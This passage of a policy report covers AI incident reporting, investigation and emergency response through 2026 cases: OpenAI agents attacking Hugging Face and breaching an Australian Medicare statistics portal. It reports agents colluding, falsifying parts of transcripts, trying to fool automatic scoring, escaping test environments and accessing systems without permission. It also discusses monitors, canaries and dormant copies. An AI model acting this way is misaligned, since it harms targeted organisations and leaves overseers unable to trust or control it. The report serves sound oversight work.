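The other banks get most of the benefit, while the bank that shares a warning takes most of the risk. A regulator might ask why the bank let the emails through, or its customers might sue. Competitors that discuss security in private may also worry about breaking antitrust law.

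The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it protects companies from liability for sharing threat information, lets competitors cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law, and keeps what they share confidential. But Congress has been renewing the law for only a few months at a time. The think tank FDD (2026) reported that one extension ran out on 30 January 2026. Another lasted until 30 September, and in November CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that the law was due to expire in December. A company deciding whether to join a long-term sharing scheme therefore cannot know whether it will still be protected next year.

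The Department of Homeland Security has also replaced a council in which companies and the government discussed threats. The old council protected its participants from liability, but the document setting up the new one, ANCHOR-CI, leaves out that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Health-ISAC's chief security officer said companies had relied on the protection to speak candidly. He represents the industry that would benefit from restoring it, but his argument is plausible because companies have a reason to share less when doing so could expose them to liability.

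### The AI centre that has not opened

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, a centre for sharing information about threats to AI security. The plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), described the centre as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). CyberScoop listed nothing newer on the subject in July 2026, which is weak evidence that the centre had not opened a year after the plan.

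An organisation separate from the federal centre has meanwhile taken the name AI-ISAC. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced a launch that October.

The government may not need a new centre for sharing AI threat information. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the technology industry's centre, argued for using the existing ones. IT-ISAC has an interest in the answer because it is one of them, but a bank facing AI-written fraud does already have a centre it trusts. However, a flaw in a widely used model concerns banks, hospitals and schools at once, and the developer would have to warn each sector's centre separately.

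In July 2026 the White House opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. According to Mondaq, it collects reports, checks them, removes duplicates and sends the confirmed ones to software makers through VINCE. It does not replace the ordinary disclosure process. According to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, Gold Eagle includes developers of openly available models, although officials did not name them.

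Gold Eagle should help with the number of reports. If three companies point similar models at the same program, they may all report the same flaw, and somebody has to read all three reports. Gold (2026) points out in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software and may not have time for this work. Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, called in August for "ruthless prioritization". But Gold Eagle was built to handle flaws that AI finds in software, not flaws in AI systems themselves. For the latter, CISA (2025) had published a playbook on how its partners could share information voluntarily.

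CISA's position is uncertain. It helps run Gold Eagle, but it has been absent from public discussions of the White House's AI task force, according to Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. Experts told Geller that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. Those operators would send many of the reports, and the task force discussed how to encourage them to report flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA.

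AI developers also share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that leading AI companies support. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes using the forum to work out how criminals might misuse AI and which safeguards work best. By April 2026, OpenAI wanted the forum, or something similar, to be faster at passing on signs of actual abuse, such as the tactics and computers attackers use. That would be closer to what an ISAC does. OpenAI did not publish how many warnings the companies had exchanged.

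### Who gets a capable model first

A warning is more useful to people who can act on it, so some developers also give defenders early access to their most capable models. These developers then have to decide which defenders to trust.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) describes Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme with several tiers. Ordinary users can get help securing their own code, while organisations that protect many others can get models that refuse fewer hacking requests. OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, purpose, security and ability to help others. As the models become more powerful, it wants users to accept stricter duties, including legal declarations and monitoring. It can also downgrade or remove their access.

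The plan prioritizes the financial sector and companies whose work protects thousands or millions of people, such as cloud providers and makers of security software. It also expands access for federal, state and local governments. This is an efficient way to start because one repair by a cloud provider can protect all its customers.

Anthropic began more narrowly, giving Mythos only to selected companies through Project Glasswing. In its plan, OpenAI criticises limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners", though it does not name Anthropic. It argues that attackers will not wait and will soon have similar models. The argument for a small group is that a criminal could steal any extra account or obtain it by lying. Each argument is sound at a different time. A developer can start with a small group when its model is far ahead and admit more defenders as open-weight models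 catch up, because the restriction then mainly hinders people who obey it.

The US government may get new models before any of them. Gold reported that an executive order from June 2026 requires a system for developers to submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. If open-weight models catch up 17 weeks after a developer submits its model, a full 30-day review would use about a quarter of that time. The government could make up for some of the delay by using the month to find urgent flaws itself.

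Small organisations are the most obvious group to miss out. OpenAI acknowledges that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities can't run these models themselves, and plans to reach them through security firms, sector organisations and government programmes. The engineer shared by 20 water utilities would be a good candidate for access, because she could also install the fixes.

One test of this approach began in September 2026, when the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and MS-ISAC, the information sharing centre for American state and local governments. Participants will use AI to find weaknesses and decide which to fix first. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) notes that many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security staff and are taking on more of their own defence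 after changes in federal support for MS-ISAC. The pilot could show whether AI makes up for the shortage of staff or only gives existing staff more weaknesses to fix.

Defenders in many countries will also have to wait. OpenAI intends to extend access "over time" to trusted democratic allies. A hospital in a country without access still benefits when someone with early access fixes software it uses, provided it installs the update. But those fixes don't help with its custom software or its own badly configured network.

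OpenAI's August 2026 open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks every organisation to treat security as urgently as an ongoing incident and to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first. It asks governments to fund essential services that lack money or staff, and to speed up trusted access. It also asks AI companies to provide models, training, hands-on help and "significant funding", although the letter names no sum and sets no deadlines.

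The letter usefully suggests measuring security firms' progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether their fixes work. AI companies could report the same things about early access. For example, the number of hospitals that have repaired their systems would be a much better measure than the number with an account.

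## Reporting and investigating incidents

Coordinated disclosure deals with flaws before they hurt anyone. After an AI system has done damage, other organisations need to hear about it quickly, and someone has to find out why it happened. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no law clearly required OpenAI to report it, and the outside investigators had to agree their questions with OpenAI first. The aviation industry has worked on both reporting and investigating incidents for fifty years.

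### How aviation separates learning from blame

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but nobody had a way of warning TWA's.

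The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. A pilot or mechanic who makes a mistake can report it to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. If the pilot reports within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation. Crimes and accidents don't qualify for this waiver.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes to find the cause and recommends changes, but it can't fine an airline or change a rule. The airline and the manufacturer supply experts, because they know the plane best, while the board writes the conclusions. Crash victims can sue, but they can't use the board's conclusions as evidence.

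Promising not to punish people who report incidents works well for individual employees of AI companies. An engineer who notices that an agent has reached the internet during a test may keep quiet if she set up the test herself, and promising not to punish her does the public little harm. Extending the same promise to her employer is harder to justify, because the company could test a dangerous model carelessly and then escape punishment by filing a report. One compromise is to bar the report from being used as evidence in court but let the authorities prove the same facts from other evidence.

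### Designing a reporting system

Governments first have to decide which events must be reported. If companies only have to report deaths, they know what is required and officials can read every report, but officials will hear about a new kind of failure only after it has killed someone. A broad definition gives earlier warning, but it could bring a small office more complaints about minor errors, such as chatbots getting dates wrong, than it can handle.

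Near misses are worth collecting because developers can often learn the same lesson from them as from an accident. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes an alleged example from 20 September 2026, in which an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. Other developers could learn from this that an alarm should also stop the run. The case against making reports compulsory is that near misses are hard to define, and that a company liable for every one it finds has a reason not to look for them. Aviation relies heavily on voluntary reports for this reason.

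Developers are well placed to report incidents because they have the model's records, but they may never hear about a patient harmed by a faulty system in a hospital. Requiring deployers such as hospitals to report as well would catch more harm, but would add paperwork for organisations with few technical staff. Employees and victims can report what companies leave out.

Who receives a report affects what people will admit. A regulator that can order a product off the market is the right body to tell in an emergency, but a company may disclose as little to it as possible. A neutral body like NASA hears franker accounts but can't issue orders. A health regulator understands hospitals, but it may miss that the same model has also failed in banks, which a central AI office could notice.

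Short reporting deadlines help others protect themselves, but first reports are often wrong, so the usual solution is to require a brief notice within days and a corrected account later. Confidentiality encourages candour and keeps useful details from criminals, but it also prevents customers from finding out which developer has the most failures. Removing a company's name from a report does little to hide its identity when only a handful of companies train frontier models.

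### What the laws require

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the California law that requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report "critical safety incidents". The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) contains the reporting rules of New York's RAISE Act. Pozza, Scott and White write in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York aligned some key definitions with California's.

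The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act sets no deadline in days for reporting incidents involving these general-purpose models, but a voluntary code of practice does. OpenAI (2026) says it was the first US company to sign the code.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
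|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | Most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or later, after a postponement |
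| EU AI Act, Article 55: general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | January 2026 |
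| New York RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | January 2027 |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that wiped a hospital's records without injuring anyone would probably not qualify. Neither state has a general requirement to report near misses, although in California a model's deception of its developer can count as a reportable incident before it has hurt anyone.

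New York's deadline is shorter than California's, and a developer can't postpone it by delaying its conclusion that an incident has happened. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, whereas New York's 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. Neither rule does much about developers that don't look for incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

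Members of the public can report incidents in California and New York, but they can't read the reports that companies file. CalMatters (2025) notes that officials may remove whatever a company calls a trade secret even from the reports that California's legislators and governor receive. California will produce an annual summary without names starting in 2027, and New York will do the same starting in 2028.

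The states also require little information. A report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The laws don't require developers to explain the cause or say whether other companies' models might fail in the same way, which is what other developers most need to know.

Both states could later let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead. New York would still get a copy of each report, but California's law doesn't require this, so California could receive less information than it does now.

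### What the public databases contain

Most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from databases that researchers and volunteers compile. The best known, the AI Incident Database, has collected cases since 2020, mainly from the press. It listed 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than for the year before, according to Stanford's AI Index. Since 2023, the OECD has run a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news stories from around the world.

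Counts like these partly measure what journalists find interesting. A fake video of a politician makes the news, but a benefits office that wrongly turns down applicants for months may not. Bengio and colleagues find good documentation of individual AI scams and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

The biggest gap in incident reporting is failures inside AI companies. In a November 2026 lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK points out that the higher figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. But if the allegation is right, someone relying on public sources would have missed about two-thirds of the cases.

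In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework to make incident reports comparable across countries. Its 29 items, seven of them mandatory, cover matters such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. The OECD separately defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which can include near misses. Companies don't have to use the framework, and it can't capture events that nobody reports.

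### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when the agents attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

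Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and announced this the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk by OpenAI to explain how the company found out. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already noticed the attack and cancelled them.

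Of the two state laws, only SB 53 was in force. Nobody has reported any deaths or injuries. The damage was probably far below $1 billion, since Hugging Face said the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, according to IBTimes UK. That leaves SB 53's rule about models deceiving their developer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts (the records of their reasoning and actions) that they examined. ExploitGym tests hacking skill, not deception, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception would probably not apply.

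But the falsified entries were small experiments, and a lawyer could argue that they did not show "materially increased catastrophic risk". If they did show this, and the 15 days ran from 20 July, OpenAI had until 4 August to report. The deadline would be later if OpenAI discovered the deception after 20 July.

If New York's law had applied, the 72-hour reporting deadline would have been 23 July, assuming that OpenAI had no reason to suspect its agents before 20 July. The same doubt about what counts as a reportable incident might arise under that law, because the definitions are shared.

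Under the EU code, a five-day reporting deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 25 July. OpenAI could reply that the EU AI Act largely exempts research on models that are not yet on the market. That argument works for the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents, but less well for GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that ran the other 5%. Regulators would also have to show that the break-in caused one of the harms in the table.

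OpenAI's public announcement came before all of these deadlines, so stricter deadlines would not have produced an earlier warning. People needed a warning before the attack. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and CyberScoop reports that the company traced the behaviour behind the breach to that period. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to report such events before anyone was hurt.

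A near-miss system might have failed too, since a company can't report a sign it has missed. But some employees may have noticed things that the company did not act on, and a confidential channel would have given them a way to report them. On 3 June, OpenAI listed incident reporting among the "more ambitious ideas" that policymakers should begin considering. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* says that in September, after the breach, the company promised to disclose such events even when it was unsure of their significance. Reuters also found that AI companies had often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

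### What the investigators could see

OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI's ran to 37 pages and the outsiders' to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had much better access than the public, within limits that OpenAI set or agreed:

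| | Open to the investigators | Closed or out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the data from 7 July onwards | The message boards in May; the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
| Records | Over 70,000 messages and files; about 1,300 transcripts | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol | The research model that ran most of the agents |
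| Questions | What the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they cooperated or hid their actions | Causes in training, safeguards, the full extent of the damage, OpenAI's own inquiry and planned fixes |
| Publication | Their own conclusions, plus a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important | Any non-public information that OpenAI chose to remove |

This access changed what people knew about the attack. Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its side and believed the agents were looking for the test answers. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning, and concluded that most were trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. To prevent a repeat, a developer would hide the answers in the first case and repair the scoring in the second.

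OpenAI claimed in its report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. Wijk and colleagues thought it likely that a filter for hacking requests, one of these safeguards, would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but checking this was out of scope. They also could not say whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. These are the questions that Hugging Face, or any other possible target, would most want an outsider to answer.

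Extra time greatly improved the investigation. OpenAI first invited the team for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a broader search. A report based on the first visit would have covered a small and possibly unrepresentative part of the attack.

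Three people still could not read that much material, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis. The agents made mistakes that the team took some time to catch, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. The same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them, but doubted they would have noticed if it had.

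METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, but independence depends on more than payment. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Crash investigators don't have this worry, because airlines can't refuse an investigation. One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence".

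METR wants more thorough investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a plan for outsiders to investigate whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would fix it. That could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower inquiry could first establish the basic facts. The six days at OpenAI were roughly equivalent to this narrower inquiry, and the fuller investigation has no legal basis yet.

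State attorneys general can demand evidence, but they are looking for violations of the law. In August, 15 states pressed OpenAI for information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California issued a subpoena in September and sued on 16 November. Its complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), alleges that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested this claim, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

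If California's account is accurate, OpenAI was far more open with researchers who could not punish it than with a prosecutor who could. This fits the reasoning behind aviation's separation of learning from blame. But OpenAI also controlled what the researchers could publish, which it can't do with a prosecutor, so the difference doesn't prove that immunity would make companies more open.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

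The United States has already tried to create an equivalent of the NTSB for computer security. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, with government officials and private experts as part-time members. In its best-known report, from April 2024, the board found that Microsoft, one of the government's main suppliers, could have prevented an intrusion in which Chinese hackers read senior US officials' email.

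The board could not compel companies to hand over documents, so it depended on their cooperation. Some members worked for technology companies and had to step aside when a review concerned a competitor. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed all the members while they were investigating how Chinese hackers had got into American telephone networks, and the board never published its findings.

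The administration could do this easily because the board rested on an executive order. Congress created the NTSB by statute and gave it its own staff, its own budget and the power to issue subpoenas. An AI investigation board would need the same, along with the right to query the model involved. OpenAI had deactivated its model and made it inaccessible before Wijk and colleagues arrived. The board would also need money for computing. In six days, Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of services that OpenAI provided free.

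## Responding to an AI emergency

Investigators can take months to explain an incident, but people have to act while an AI agent is still inside somebody's computers, before they know why it is there. On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published a playbook for such cases. The playbook's ten practices, set out in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, are voluntary and meant mainly for organisations that train or test agents.

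The playbook covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks the limits its operator set. While an ordinary cyberattack targets a computer system, a control incident starts from an AI system, so the organisation best placed to stop the attack is often not the one under attack.

### From detection to standing down

A response has seven steps. At most of them, the people who can act have power only over their own systems.

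| Step | Who can act | With what power |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Developer, cloud provider, organisation under attack | Each can monitor its own systems; outsiders have no general right to see a developer's records |
| Decide how serious it is | Developer, national cyber agency, AISI or CAISI | The agencies can mostly only advise |
| Notify those affected | Developer | AI reporting laws in the EU and some US states require reports to officials, not to victims |
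| Contain | Developer, cloud provider, organisation under attack, police | Owners can switch off their own systems; cloud providers can suspend customers under their contracts; police need a suspected crime |
| Restore service | Organisation under attack, sector regulator | The owner decides, unless a regulator has the power to keep an unsafe service closed |
| Inform the public | Organisation under attack, developer, ministers | Mostly their own choice |
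| Stand down | Each organisation for itself | No special power, unless the government has declared a general emergency |

Developers have the best chance of detecting a control incident because they can read both an agent's reasoning and its network traffic. Under the playbook, they should monitor both and plant decoys, called "canaries", that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. They should also attack their own monitors to find weaknesses, since an agent may do the same.

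Responders then have to decide how drastic to be. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes three classes of response to catastrophic incidents. The mildest is to isolate particular systems, the next is to shut down networks or computing on a national scale, and the last is to cut off electricity, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. He also separates accidents from deliberate attempts by an AI system to escape control. Accidents call for automatic circuit breakers, like the halts that stop trading when a stock market falls too fast, while deliberate attempts require people to escalate step by step because a hostile system adapts.

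Responders may find it hard to tell an accident from a hostile system in time to act. Investigators spent six days on the Hugging Face attack and still could not answer every question about the agents. A responder with ten minutes would do better to choose measures that make sense in either case, such as cancelling the agents' login credentials.

Cancelling credentials matters because an agent often has access to several online services at once, so it may carry on elsewhere after one infected machine is disconnected. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 workshop where more than 400 people discussed this problem. Under the playbook, developers should automatically shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence.

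If a developer refuses to do this, few officials can force it to. CISA can order a federal civilian agency to disconnect a computer, but it can only advise a private company. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the developer if it refuses. But that power concerns models on the market, and several of the agents that caused trouble in 2026 ran on internal models.

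Before restarting, a developer should rebuild its systems from clean copies and replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. If the developer penalises a model still in training every time a monitor catches it, the model may learn to avoid the monitor instead of learning to behave. The playbook warns against any recovery that makes later misbehaviour harder to detect.

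Telling the public early carries the same risk as publishing a security flaw before there is a fix. Ending the response early is also risky. Gruetzemacher points out that a hostile system could leave dormant copies behind, so if responders reconnect everything before removing those copies, the emergency could start again.

### The Medicare portal, day by day

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent found that it could make the server run instructions sent through the public page without a password. It read internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients'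 records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released in November. The parliamentary hearing about the breach took place 109 days after it occurred, counting in Australian dates.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's discovery | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 | OpenAI, by monitoring the agent as it worked; Services Australia, by checking its logs |
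| Discovery to notice | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 | OpenAI; Parliament, by setting a legal deadline |
| Notice to somebody reading it | 10 to 11 September | 1 | OpenAI, by telephoning; Services Australia, by watching the inbox |
| Reading to taking the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 | Services Australia, by working through the weekend or asking for help |
| Portal offline to the prime minister's office knowing | 15 to 19 September | 4 | Services Australia and its minister's office |
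| Prime minister's office to the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 | The prime minister |
| Public announcement to the hearing | 24 September to 6 October | 12 | Parliament |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It found the breach only through a review of old agent runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, but he conceded that it would have been better to send a warning with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

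A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have moved the notice up 26 days, to 15 August. But this breach was probably too minor to count under New York's rule. To help in this case, a deadline would have to cover any unauthorised access to someone else's system.

The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. in an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and found the email almost 36 hours later, although the agency had a round-the-clock security operations centre. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* notes that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman about a week before the email. OpenAI could evidently reach senior people in the government when it wanted to.

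The next delay included a weekend. Services Australia began checking the flaw on Monday, confirmed it on Tuesday, and told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber agency, the same day. The portal went offline 34 minutes after ASD learned of the flaw. By then it had been online for 88 days since the breach, with a flaw that anyone else could have exploited.

Nobody at Services Australia had told the country's AI Safety Institute about the breach. When a minister's adviser asked about this on 19 September, the agency's security chief replied that his team had focused on the breach as a cyber incident. That was a reasonable place to start, but AI specialists might have asked OpenAI sooner which other Australian systems its agents had tried to enter. The institute could not have demanded an answer, however. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* describes it as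 an advisory body without statutory powers.

The breach did little damage, so the delays had little consequence, and they were fairly normal. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that a false tip from an Anthropic model to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini. Services Australia has also been slow, reporting 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. A 2024 audit by ANAO, the federal auditor, had found the agency's handling of cyber incidents only partly effective.

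On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review's findings. The review creates no duty to report and sets no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, although news reports described mandatory reporting as settled. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the review as recommending that the government "consider" time-bound reporting. The review also recommends exploring protections for developers that promptly report incidents and near misses. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

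### Who should be on call

Governments can create a dedicated AI response team, add an AI desk to an existing cyber team, or leave the response to sector teams that share a few specialists.

A dedicated team would know how AI agents behave and whom to call at each developer. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023, although it can only coordinate and advise. But a hospital whose computers fail doesn't know whether AI is involved, so it will call whoever it normally calls, and a separate AI team will hear about it second-hand.

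The main argument for putting an AI desk inside the national cyber agency is that the agency already has contacts that a new team would need years to build. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 and helped with 337 of them, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. It also warned 8,500 organisations that attackers might already be in their systems. In its August letter on cyber defence, OpenAI asked governments to strengthen existing channels.

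Britain is moving towards this model. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that ministers have asked the NCSC and AISI to develop ways to contain incidents involving agents. The two already work together on warnings. AISI tested two OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, on a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. Both broke in on every completed run. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC used the result to urge organisations to fix flaws within hours, while cautioning that the simulation had no capable security team to evade.

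A cyber agency can still overlook its AI desk amid its other work. At Services Australia, competent security staff treated the breach as a server vulnerability and rated its impact low, an assessment that was correct but incomplete.

Sector teams know how to keep a service running. A hospital specialist will know which machines a ward can do without for an hour, while an AI expert or a spy agency probably won't. The information sharing centres already connect organisations in each sector, though most were set up to exchange warnings rather than to direct an emergency response. The weakness of sector teams is that they can duplicate each other's work. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and if each sector negotiates separately with the same developer, they will all ask for the same records.

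The AI desk looks like the best starting point for most countries, as long as its staff are required to call the national AI institute when an AI agent may be involved. The case for a dedicated team is stronger in countries where AI developers are based, because the team can reach their offices in person.

### Plans and exercises

Written plans for AI emergencies have multiplied since 2025. Gruetzemacher lists proposals from the think tank RAND, the research organisation Apollo and Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, most of them less than a year old when he wrote. In February 2025, China added "artificial intelligence security" incidents to its national emergency plan, which also covers earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A Chinese standards committee has since adapted the country's four-stage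 disaster system to AI.

Gruetzemacher claims that a response should work even if detection works poorly. This is hard to reconcile with the Medicare breach, where nobody could respond for 54 days because nobody knew about it. His framework is for catastrophes, which he thinks would often be easier to notice, but a catastrophe may start small.

Exercises are the obvious way to test such plans before an emergency. In a tabletop exercise, officials and companies talk through an invented emergency and find out where they would get stuck. CISA held two with AI companies in 2024 before writing its playbook on information sharing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes exercises with AI scenarios among its criteria for rating countries' readiness. But in May 2026, participants in the NIST workshop were still asking for exercises about failing AI agents. Little has been published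 about what any national exercise has revealed, and real incidents have so far been more informative.

Developers could make the exercises more realistic by sharing the scenarios they work out when analysing how their own safeguards might fail, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests. A useful exercise would also include people outside the AI industry. For example, the organisers could tell a health agency at 3 a.m. on a Saturday that an AI agent has the agency's passwords, give it a developer's telephone number that nobody answers, and time how long the agency takes to cancel the passwords.

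### Across borders

Australia had to respond to an agent controlled by OpenAI, a company in San Francisco. On 17 September, ASD helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security team for 22 September. Services Australia spoke to the company sooner, but that depended on OpenAI's willingness to talk. Even close allies can lose access to American models. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from testing them, and that AISI has since resumed its tests.

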